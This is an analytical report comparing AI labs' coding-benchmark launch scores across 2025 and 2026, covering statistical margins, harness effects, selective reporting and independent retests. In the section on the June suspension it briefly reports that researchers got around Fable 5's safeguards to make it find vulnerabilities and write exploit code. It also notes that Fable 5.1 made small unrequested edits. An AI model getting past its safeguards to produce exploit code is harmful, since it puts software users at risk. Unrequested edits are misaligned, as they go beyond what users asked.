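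Someone who wants to know what a model can do at any price might prefer the best-of-many scores, but most of them come from Anthropic. OpenAI's models might also have gained several points from repeated attempts and a good way of choosing among them, so a ranking that compares Anthropic's best-of-many scores with its rivals' ordinary ones favors Anthropic partly because it published such scores. Extra attempts also cost more, and most developers don't run a coding agent several times on each bug.

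### Google's three weeks

Google led only once, and its lead is the least secure in the table. *Gemini 2.5* (Kavukcuoglu, 2025) reported a score of 63.8% on March 25, and developers could try the model the same day. The score beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 62.3% by 1.5 points, and Google stayed ahead for 22 days, until OpenAI released o3. Google never led if the comparison uses Anthropic's 70.3% instead.

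Even Gemini's 1.5-point lead over Claude 3.7 may result from counting tasks that Anthropic left out as failures. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, which collects Anthropic's published results, gives Claude's ordinary score as 63.7%. Epoch AI explains that Anthropic used only 489 of the 500 tasks for this model. If the other 11 are counted as failures, the score falls to 62.3%. On the tasks it ran, Claude was 0.1 points behind Gemini, a difference of less than one task.

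It is also unclear what Google's score measured. Kavukcuoglu attributed it to a "custom agent setup", and *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5* noted that the company did not specify the coding agent. A later table in Google DeepMind's *Hands-on with Gemini 2.5* lists 2.5 Pro at 59.6% with a single attempt and 67.2% with multiple attempts. The table's results on other tests also differ from the March ones, so it probably describes a later version of the model and can't show how Google got the March score. But if the March model would also have scored about 60% with one attempt, Google did not lead under the single-attempt rule either.

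### GPT-5 and the 23 missing tasks

The closest contest of 2025 was in the first week of August. On August 5, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported a score of 74.5%. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% and called GPT-5 state of the art.

Anthropic had run all 500 tasks, while OpenAI had run 477 because the reference solutions to the other 23 did not reliably pass on its computers. OpenAI disclosed this and listed the 23 tasks, and Anthropic had already mentioned the difference in its notes on August 5. There is no sign that OpenAI excluded the tasks to help GPT-5, and it had also excluded 23 tasks when it tested codex-1 in May.

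The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's run could have erased its 0.4-point lead over Opus 4.1, though. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the other 477, so its score on the full benchmark would have been between 71.4%, if it failed all 23, and 76.0%, if it solved them all. To beat Opus 4.1 on all 500 tasks, it needed to solve at least 16 of the 23. It had solved about three in four of the others, so in August it seemed reasonable to expect that it would.

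Five weeks later, on September 15, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) said that the company had fixed the problem and now reported results on all 500 tasks. Neowin's *OpenAI releases GPT‑5-Codex, a new GPT-5 model optimized for agentic coding* gives the new figures. GPT-5 scored 72.8%, 1.7 points below Opus 4.1. GPT-5-Codex, a version that OpenAI had trained further for programming, scored 74.5%, the same as Opus 4.1.

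So by OpenAI's own count, GPT-5 never took the lead on the full benchmark. If the missing tasks explain the whole drop, GPT-5 solved only about seven of them. Some of the drop may be due to luck or other changes to the test, because leaving out a few awkward tasks usually changes a score less than this. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks in its own tests, calculated that this changes the score of the smaller GPT-5 Mini by only 0.1 points.

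Replacing 74.9% with 72.8% moves 53 days in the lead from OpenAI to Anthropic, which then leads continuously from May 22 to November 19. OpenAI's spring scores are less sensitive to this kind of change. Even if o3 had failed every task that OpenAI left out, it would have scored 65.9% and still beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### How large a lead has to be

The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are a sample of the bugs that programmers meet. With 500 different bugs of the same kind, every score would have come out slightly higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that chance difference. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 75% on 500 tasks:

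√(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points

Each model's score has its own error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap between two scores is 1.9 × √2, or about 2.7 points. By the usual 95% standard, a lead has to be about twice that, or 5.4 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation. GPT-5's lead of 0.4 points was about a seventh of one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much almost 90% of the time.

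This calculation is somewhat too strict. Both models try the same bugs and often fail on the same ones, so the errors in their scores partly cancel. The gap depends only on the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't. If these make up a share d of the n tasks, and the gap is small, its standard error is roughly √(d/n). When d is 15%, the standard error is 1.7 points, and a lead has to reach about 3.4 points to be meaningful. The launch announcements don't give results task by task, so outsiders can't calculate d from them, but no plausible value would make a lead of 0.4 points meaningful.

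Opus 4.5's three-point lead over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is harder to judge. It would pass the 95% test if the models had different results on fewer than about 12% of the tasks, which is quite possible when each solves around 80%. It was the best-supported lead after May 2025, and it lasted 17 days before GPT-5.2 cut it to 0.9 points.

Scores also vary by chance when the same model repeats the same tasks. The makers of the coding tool Trae found that OpenAI's o4-mini, run in their harness, solved between 54.4% and 55.8% of the tasks. Verdent's *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5's score differed by up to 1.2 points depending on which company's servers ran it. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but not the luck in which tasks were chosen. Anthropic evidently averaged runs for Opus 4.1, because no single run on 500 tasks can produce a score of 74.5%.

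### The same launches under different rules

The rules change the number of days in front as follows:

- With available models, ordinary scores and any margin, Anthropic has 295 days, OpenAI 118 and Google 22.
- With OpenAI's later figure for GPT-5, and ties going to the company already in front, Anthropic has 348 days, OpenAI 65 and Google 22.
- With announced models included, Anthropic has 224 days, OpenAI 211 and Google none.
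- With extra computing allowed, Anthropic has 405 days, OpenAI 30 and Google none.
- With only leads that pass the stricter 95% test, Anthropic has 29 days and OpenAI six, and for the other 400 days nobody has a clear lead.

The clear leads are Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 13 points over o3-mini and codex-1's 8.3 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The released o3's lead of 5.3 points is just short of the required 5.9 or so. With the 3.4-point threshold, o3 would qualify and the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet might. No lead after May 22, 2025, qualifies under either threshold.

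The ordinary scores of available models, with OpenAI's later figure for GPT-5, are the right ones for identifying the best model a developer could use on a given day. The 95% test is better for judging whether one lab was really ahead of another. It suggests that launch scores from late May 2025 onward don't reliably show whether Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead. The two labs may have been equally good and released models at different times, or Anthropic may have had a small, steady advantage, since a benchmark of 500 tasks can't reliably detect a difference of one or two points.

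### What the labs chose for themselves

The scores have sampling error, and the labs also ran their tests in different ways. For GPT-5, OpenAI added a short prompt telling the model to check its solutions thoroughly, and reported that the same prompt did not help o3. It tested GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, but tested codex-1 at medium because users would get that setting. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 a planning tool that it did not give Claude 4.

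Such choices can change a score by much more than the margins in the table. OpenAI reported 68.1% for o4-mini, about 13 points above Trae's results for the same model. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found a six-point gap between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

A lab doesn't necessarily get the highest score from its own model. In late December 2024, an open-source agent running the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third on the public SWE-bench leaderboard, while Anthropic's own entry with the same model ranked ninth (Ganhotra, 2024, *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*). A launch score is therefore better read as a score the model has reached than as the highest it can reach.

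Labs also choose which models to compare. The tables in OpenAI's GPT-5 announcement for developers include eight models, all made by OpenAI, so readers could not use them to check its state-of-the-art claim against Opus 4.1. Anthropic included rivals when it launched Claude 4. Axios' *Anthropic unveils the latest Claudes with claim to AI coding crown* (2025) treated the launch as a bid for first place. Anthropic called Opus 4 "the world's best coding model" even though Sonnet 4, at a fifth of the price, had scored 0.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. It had other grounds for the claim, including Opus 4's score on Terminal-Bench and its ability to work for hours on one task, so even Anthropic did not treat the top SWE-bench Verified score as decisive.

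Launch scores are more useful for following large changes over time. In December 2024, the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 49.0% and 48.9%. A year later, the two companies' best models scored 80.9% and 80.0%. By its own figures, each company had gained more than 31 points, and the gap between them remained less than one point. Contamination may have inflated the later scores, and OpenAI eventually stopped reporting the benchmark for that reason.

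## Launch scores in 2026

In 2026 the labs stopped using SWE-bench Verified as a shared test. OpenAI left it out of its first coding launch of the year, and Anthropic had dropped it by September. By November, Anthropic's main table for its newest model had no version of SWE-bench. The labs kept using Terminal-Bench, but it went from version 2.0 to 4.0, and scores from different versions can't be ranked together.

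As a result, OpenAI and Anthropic could both claim first place for much of the year, though the scores show a rough sequence. OpenAI was ahead on two of the three main tests in February and March, and Anthropic was far ahead on most tests in June. The two were about level in September, and in November Anthropic was ahead again on the tests it chose. Anthropic led by about 20 points on SWE-bench Pro with Claude Mythos Preview in April and with Claude Fable 5 in June, compared with a largest lead of 13 points on SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

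The table shows which company led each test on selected dates, with its score followed by the best score from a rival. It includes only models that ordinary customers could use. The scores come from the labs' own publications, some of which appeared after the date in the row. A dash means the labs published no current scores to compare.

| Date | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench | FrontierCode |
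|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 5, after both launches | Anthropic, 80.9 to 80.0 | OpenAI, 56.8 to 53.4 | OpenAI, 77.3 to 65.4 (v2.0) | – |
| March 5, after GPT-5.4 | Anthropic, 80.9 to 80.6 | OpenAI, 57.7 to 54.2 | OpenAI, 77.3 to 68.5 (v2.0) | – |
| June 8, before Fable 5 | Anthropic, 88.6 to 80.6 | Anthropic, 69.2 to 58.6 | OpenAI, 83.4 to 82.7 (v2.1) | Anthropic, 34.3 to 25.5 (v1, Main) |
| June 9, after Fable 5 | Anthropic, 95.0 to 80.6 | Anthropic, 80.0 to 58.6 | Anthropic, 84.3 to 83.4 (v2.1) | Anthropic, 46.3 to 25.5 (v1, Main) |
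| June 12 to July 1, Fable 5 suspended | Anthropic, 88.6 to 80.6 | Anthropic, 69.2 to 58.6 | OpenAI, 83.4 to 82.7 (v2.1) | Anthropic, 34.3 to 25.5 (v1, Main) |
| September 1, after Fable 5.1 | – | Anthropic, 81.2 to 64.6 | Anthropic, 55.8 to 37.3 (v4.0) | Anthropic, 53.5 to 47.5 (v1.1, Main) |
| September 3, after GPT-6 Astra | – | Anthropic, 81.2; no score for Astra | OpenAI, 57.9 to 55.8 (v4.0) | Anthropic, 53.5 to 53.3 (v1.1, Main) |
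| November 9, after Fable 5.2 | – | – | – | Anthropic, 49.1 to 42.8 (v2.0) |

### Two launches on February 5

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a coding model on February 5. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved an average of 80.8% of SWE-bench Verified over 25 runs. That was 0.1 points below Opus 4.5 and 0.8 points above GPT-5.2. When prompted to use tools more than 100 times, Opus 4.6 reached 81.4%, which would have been a record, but Anthropic kept the 80.8% score in its table.

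OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) reported 56.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and called both results industry highs. It gave no score on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI considered narrower and more open to contamination. Anthropic's system card, the technical report that comes with a launch, had no score on SWE-bench Pro, so each company led on a test the other had left out.

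OpenAI's record on SWE-bench Pro was a small improvement. Its previous coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had scored 56.4%, and the new one solved about three more of the 731 tasks. The lead over Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was larger, at 3.4 points, based on the 53.4% that Anthropic published elsewhere. But a lead on SWE-bench Pro has to reach about five points to pass the stricter 95% test used above for 2025.

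Terminal-Bench 2.0 was the only coding test in both launches. Anthropic's table put Opus 4.6 first at 65.4%, ahead of OpenAI's best earlier result of 64.7%, but OpenAI reported 77.3% for GPT-5.3-Codex the same day. Most of OpenAI's lead came from the harness, because OpenAI ran its model in Codex and Anthropic used the plain Terminus-2 harness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists GPT-5.3-Codex at 64.7% in Terminus-2, slightly below Opus 4.6.

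The higher score mattered to people who used Codex, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI had the better model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also has only 89 tasks, so even a 12-point gap narrowly fails the stricter 95% significance test. At launch, GPT-5.3-Codex worked only in OpenAI's own products, so companies such as Cursor had to wait for access.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, solving one task fewer than Opus 4.6. In the common harness, Terminus-2, it scored 68.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, ahead of both February 5 models. Google therefore led Terminal-Bench in that harness, while OpenAI led when each lab chose its own.

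OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5 and described it as bringing the coding ability of GPT-5.3-Codex into a general-purpose model. The scores fit that description. GPT-5.4 scored 57.7% on SWE-bench Pro, 0.9 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex, and was 2.2 points lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

### Mythos Preview and the spring releases

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, but released it only to a limited group of cybersecurity teams and companies that maintain critical software, under a program named Project Glasswing. Anthropic later said that models of this class had become good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to pose significant risks, and that it wanted stronger safeguards before a general release.

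Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Its Pro score was 20 points above that of GPT-5.4, the highest-scoring model that ordinary customers could use. That gap is about four times what the stricter 95% test requires.

The launch of Mythos Preview resembled OpenAI's early announcement of o3 in December 2024, except that some outside organizations were already using Mythos Preview for real work. It doesn't belong in a count of the models developers could choose, because Anthropic gave access to only a few, whom it had selected for security work. Its launch score was the highest anyone had published, and is evidence of what Anthropic could build.

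That spring, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a week later, and Anthropic then released Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same on at least one outside test. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) lists them at 41.3% and 40.8%, with an error of about six points on each.

The results for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 were more clearly split. It scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, more than ten points above the 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the two models were nearly level, with GPT-5.5 ahead by 0.7 points.

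The difference came partly from OpenAI's slow progress on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, and four models later GPT-5.5 scored only three points more. OpenAI's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose much faster, from 62.2% with GPT-5.2 to 77.3% with GPT-5.3-Codex. Either OpenAI's models were improving mainly at command-line work, or something about SWE-bench Pro was holding their scores down.

### Fable 5

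On June 9, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to Project Glasswing partners. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5, as customers received it, solved 80.0% of SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder reported 80.3%, which the system card lists as Mythos 5's score. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by 21.4 points, or roughly nine standard errors. It also passed Mythos Preview by 2.2 points, so the public waited about two months for a model at that level.

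The lead was just as large on FrontierCode, a newer benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, basing them on real changes to those projects. A patch has to pass hidden tests, as in SWE-bench, but it is also graded on quality, such as whether it adds the tests it should and avoids forbidden shortcuts. On the Main set of tasks, Fable 5 scored 46.3%, Opus 4.8 34.3% and GPT-5.5 25.5%. On Diamond, the hardest set, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and GPT-5.5 5.7%.

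Anthropic published these comparisons, but two outside companies also found large leads for Fable 5. Cursor measured an 8.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 in its own harness, and Mercor found a 24-point lead over the best OpenAI model it had tested.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 was the exception. Fable 5 scored 84.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex, a difference of less than one task out of 89. Fable 5's safeguards explain much of why the gap was so small. The model came with classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, dangerous biology or copying the model. When a classifier flagged a request, Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions. But Terminal-Bench includes security work, and in 20.9% of the benchmark runs Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished the task.

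Mythos 5, which doesn't have Fable 5's safeguards, scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score by about 3.7 points. They had almost no effect on its SWE-bench Pro score. Of the two models, only Mythos 5, which most people couldn't buy, clearly beat GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

### The June suspension

Customers had Fable 5 for three days before Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not cover US citizens or any other Anthropic model.

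The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. It therefore switched both models off for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it also trained a new classifier to block the technique.

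Access came back in stages:

- On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations.
- On June 30, it lifted the controls on both models. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.
- On July 1, Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own services. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer.

The gap lasted 19 days, and its effect on who held the lead depends on the test. On SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic kept the lead because Opus 4.8 was still on sale, but its margin over OpenAI fell from 21.4 points to 10.6 and then rose again. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, first place passed to Anthropic on June 9, to OpenAI on June 12 and back to Anthropic on July 1, although no lab released a new model on either of the last two dates.

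A count of days in the lead should exclude the 19 days if it measures what developers could use, but include them if it compares the labs' research, since Anthropic's model was no worse on June 13 than on June 11. Mixing the two measures would make it look as if labs were rapidly overtaking each other in June, when the two changes had a legal cause.

The Fable 5 that returned was also slightly different. Anthropic said the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests would go to Opus 4.8. The launch scores are for the June 9 version. Fable 5's lead on SWE-bench Pro was far too large for the change to matter, but on Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI would be ahead if the new classifier lowered Fable 5's score by just one more point.

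The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). For both companies that summer, the announcement date was therefore a poor guide to when most developers could use a model.

### How quickly OpenAI closed the gap

Sol, the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, caught up with Fable 5 on some tests but stayed well behind on others. It was 0.6 points ahead on Terminal-Bench 3.0, with each model run in its own company's harness. Sol scored 72.7% and Fable 5 scored 69.9% on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks written from scratch to avoid contamination. Fable 5 kept a six-point lead on FrontierCode's Main tasks, now in version 1.1.

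Sol scored 64.6% on SWE-bench Pro. This was OpenAI's largest gain of the year on that test, but Sol was still more than 15 points behind Fable 5 and 13 behind April's Mythos Preview.

Anthropic then moved ahead again with Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that it scored 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, about nine points above Sol. This put Opus 5 first and turned a near tie into a substantial lead. On SWE-bench Pro, where Anthropic already led, Opus 5 scored 79.2%, nearly as much as Fable 5.

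OpenAI next released GPT-6 Astra, 86 days after Fable 5's launch. Astra scored 53.3% on FrontierCode's Main tasks and Fable 5 scored 53.5%, so OpenAI had effectively closed the 21-point gap from June. The June and September figures come from different versions of the benchmark, but each version tested both companies' models on the same tasks.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the original SWE-bench Pro without having closed the gap, and its announcement of GPT-6 Astra doesn't include one. On the revised version from October, Astra finished 2.5 points behind Opus 5, which suggests that the true gap had become small or that the new test was too easy to show a larger one.

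### Two days in September

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, and OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model "the best model for software engineering to date", and its coding table compared Astra with models from Anthropic and Google, unlike the GPT-5 tables of August 2025.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Best Claude model | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
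|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% (Fable 5.1) | 19.1% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 73.7% (Opus 5) | 73.8% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, Extended | 64.5% | 64.9% (Fable 5) | 56.3% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, Main | 53.3% | 53.5% (Fable 5) | 43.6% |

OpenAI and Anthropic each led on two tests, but no margin was large enough to show which company was ahead. On DeepSWE, all three companies were within half a task of one another. Google's model, from its faster, cheaper Flash line, would have been first on that test without Astra.

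OpenAI's claim looks stronger when single models are compared. The best Claude scores in the table came from three different models. Astra beat Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest, on all four tests, and beat Opus 5 on three. A developer who wanted one model for everything had slightly more reason to choose Astra, which cost the same per word as Fable 5.1.

A two-point difference on Terminal-Bench 4.0 means little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each Claude model, after ten or more runs per task. Those errors match what one would get by treating every run as a separate task. The benchmark has only 66 tasks, so the choice of tasks adds further uncertainty. Mythos 5.1, the restricted form of the same Claude model, scored 60.9% and would have put Anthropic back in front.

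FrontierCode raises the separate question of what a lab may tell its model before the test. Fable 5.1 did worse than the older Fable 5 on the Main tasks because, when it worked harder, it made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighboring file. FrontierCode fails any patch that goes beyond the task, even if the extra change is useful. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, but it reported the score without that instruction.

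OpenAI added an instruction for Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files, and to follow the project's conventions. OpenAI said that the wording resembled part of Astra's normal instructions in Codex and that it had not tuned the wording for the benchmark. This is a fair way to test the product people use, but the 2.4-point difference between Astra and Fable 5.1 on the Main tasks could come from the instruction.

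Astra's position in September looks stronger in the test results Anthropic published in November than in OpenAI's launch table. FrontierSWE, a test from the company Proximal, gives models up to 20 hours for tasks such as rewriting a large physics program in another programming language. On the test's second version, Astra scored 65.5% and Fable 5.1 scored 56.3%. On FrontierCode 2.0, Astra scored 42.8% and Fable 5.1 scored 32.4%.

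Opus 5 scored 52% on FrontierSWE, so OpenAI probably led Anthropic by about nine points on very long tasks in September. That estimate is uncertain because the test has only 34 tasks. The FrontierCode gap is harder to interpret, because Fable 5.1 had already lost marks for unrequested edits and Anthropic's November table has no score for Opus 5. The FrontierSWE lead was still OpenAI's best-supported lead of the second half of the year, but neither company included it in its September launch table.

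Astra's start date is also slightly uncertain, because OpenAI gave it to a limited set of organizations on launch day and said paying ChatGPT users and outside developers would get it over the following days.

### New tests in November

During the autumn, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Google released its Gemini 4 family, which includes models named Argon, Neon and Carbon. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives two coding comparisons:

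| Test | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |

Fable 5.2 ranked first on both FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE. Anthropic led OpenAI by 6.3 points on the first and 4.4 on the second, much smaller leads than in June. Anthropic also priced Fable 5.2 a fifth lower than Fable 5.1.

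Which lab led still depended on the test. Opus 5.5 beat Astra by 2.7 points on FrontierCode 2.0 but lost to it by 3.2 on FrontierSWE. Between the releases of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, Anthropic could claim first place for producing code that a project's maintainers would accept, and OpenAI could claim it for very long jobs.

Google was closer than it had been for most of the year. Gemini 4 Carbon was within two points of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, at medium effort, while Fable 5.2 ran at a higher setting. Anthropic's table leaves out Argon and Neon, so it doesn't cover Google's whole range.

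It also compares Fable 5.2 with an OpenAI model that was about to be out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, so the 6.3-point lead is only over Astra's predecessor.

By this point, the tests a lab left out of its table were almost as informative as the ones it included. Anthropic's November page has no row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 or DeepSWE, the two tests on which Astra had beaten every public Claude model. OpenAI had left out SWE-bench Pro in September, when its last score on that test was more than 16 points behind. Some of these omissions may be innocent, since labs regularly replace tests that have become too easy or unreliable. Both companies also published losing results, including Astra's on FrontierCode. But a lab that picks from half a dozen coding tests can usually find one on which its new model comes first.

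### Other labs

No model from xAI, Meta, Amazon or a Chinese lab holds first place in any of the launch scores above. However, the comparison tables for Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 don't include any models from these labs, which weakens the evidence that they were behind.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the main coding tests, when an outside company, Artificial Analysis, ran it in late 2026. OpenAI had claimed the lead on the same test in September. On the revised SWE-bench Pro, Moonshot trailed Anthropic but finished slightly ahead of OpenAI.

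## Outside retests and audits of the benchmarks

Launch scores come from the companies selling the models. Outside groups have checked them by running rival models under the same conditions and by looking for faults in the tests. In their results, most of the narrow leads of 2025 and early 2026 are ties, and Google has a lead in November 2025 that did not appear in the launch scores. The size of Anthropic's big lead of June 2026 remains uncertain after these checks.

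### The same harness for every model

As of July 2025, Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) listed one run each for three models from 2024 on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 38.0% of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 29.8%, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini solved 27.2%. Anthropic's 8.2-point lead is about half the gap between the two labs' own figures, but it still passes the stricter 95% test. HAL did not list o1 or o3-mini, the models with which OpenAI caught up that winter.

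By September 2026, the testing company Vals AI had published 88 results on SWE-bench Verified, 84 of them from the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. It kept each provider's default settings but set the limit on text length as high as possible. Epoch AI designed a similar retest, with a simple prompt close to the one SWE-bench's developers use. Those developers reran the benchmark on the then-current models in February 2026. In *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Willison (2026) welcomed the results because they were not self-reported by the labs.

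The table gives Vals AI's scores for models that led, or nearly led, between March 2025 and March 2026. The last column shows the difference between each score and the lab's own. OpenAI published no score for the two models marked with a dash. The comparison for GPT-5 uses OpenAI's later figure for all 500 tasks.

| Released | Company | Model | Vals AI score | Change from lab's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
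| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | −9.4 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 69.0% | −3.8 |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | −7.2 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | +0.2 |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | −4.5 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | −4.2 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | −2.6 |
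| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.0% | – |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | −1.8 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | – |

Almost every model scored lower in retests than its maker had reported, but Gemini 3 Pro did not, and this changes the ranking. In the launch scores, it came one point short of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never held first place. In Vals AI's harness, it beat Sonnet 4.5 by 6.4 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by 6.6, both more than the roughly 5.5 points required by the stricter 95% test. Google therefore probably had the best available model when it released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. The lead lasted six days at most, because Opus 4.5 then solved exactly as many tasks. It may have lasted only one day, since OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19 and Vals AI does not list that model.

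The other contests in the table are ties. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 are one point apart. The four models from February and March 2026 come from three companies, and the best of them solved only four more tasks out of 500 than the worst.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop in score of any model in the table. The custom setup behind its launch score seems to have helped a good deal. But Vals AI does not list Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results can't show whether Google's three-week lead in spring 2025 was real.

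Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, used SWE-bench Pro to test the two models competing for the lead in August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 was ahead on the public tasks, 23.1% to 22.7%, but Opus 4.1 was ahead on tasks taken from private code, 17.8% to 14.9%. One would expect this kind of reversal from two models of about the same ability.

Vals AI's last update, on September 1, 2026, has Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0%, three tasks ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4%, with GPT-5.6 Sol third at 96.2%. DeepSeek's model solved all 42 of the tasks that would take a person one to four hours, while Sol missed one and Opus 5 missed four. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because the best ones solve nearly every task. The list still shows something the labs' own tables left out, that DeepSeek and xAI had models among the top four.

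### How much the harness changes the ranking

CAIS and Vals AI each ran a few models twice, once in a minimal harness and once in the developer's commercial agent, and the two groups got opposite results.

| Model | Benchmark and tester | Minimal harness | Company's own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro, CAIS | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-bench Pro, CAIS | 38.3% | 50.7% |
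| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro, CAIS | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | 88.6% | 85.8% |

In the CAIS results, GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three, scored higher in Codex than the full GPT-5.4 did in the plain harness. The older GPT-5's scores in the two harnesses differed by 25 points, more than any lead one lab has held over another on this benchmark.

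Vals AI found that GPT-5.5 scored six points lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.8 scored almost three points lower in Claude Code. Both models probably scored lower because they spent less time on each task. GPT-5.5 averaged under two minutes per task in Codex and about seven in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.8 was about four times faster in Claude Code. The commercial agents may stop sooner by design, which saves customers money. If so, these results are weak evidence of which harness is better when both get the same time.

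The result of the March 2026 contest on SWE-bench Pro depends on the choice of harness. CAIS could not reproduce OpenAI's winning score for GPT-5.4, even in Codex. Claude Opus 4.6, running in the plain harness, beat GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points when both used that harness and by 2.0 points when GPT-5.4 ran in Codex. The 6.2-point gap passes the stricter 95% test, but the 2.0-point gap is far too small to pass. If GPT-5.4 is allowed to use OpenAI's own harness, the fair verdict is a tie.

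OpenAI did come first that month on APEX-SWE, a benchmark that the data company Mercor made with Cognition. GPT-5.3-Codex had the top score, 41.5%, on tasks such as connecting software systems and diagnosing failures (Hiremath, Kottamasu and colleagues, 2026). Scores on this benchmark have an error of about six points, so the result only weakly supports an OpenAI lead.

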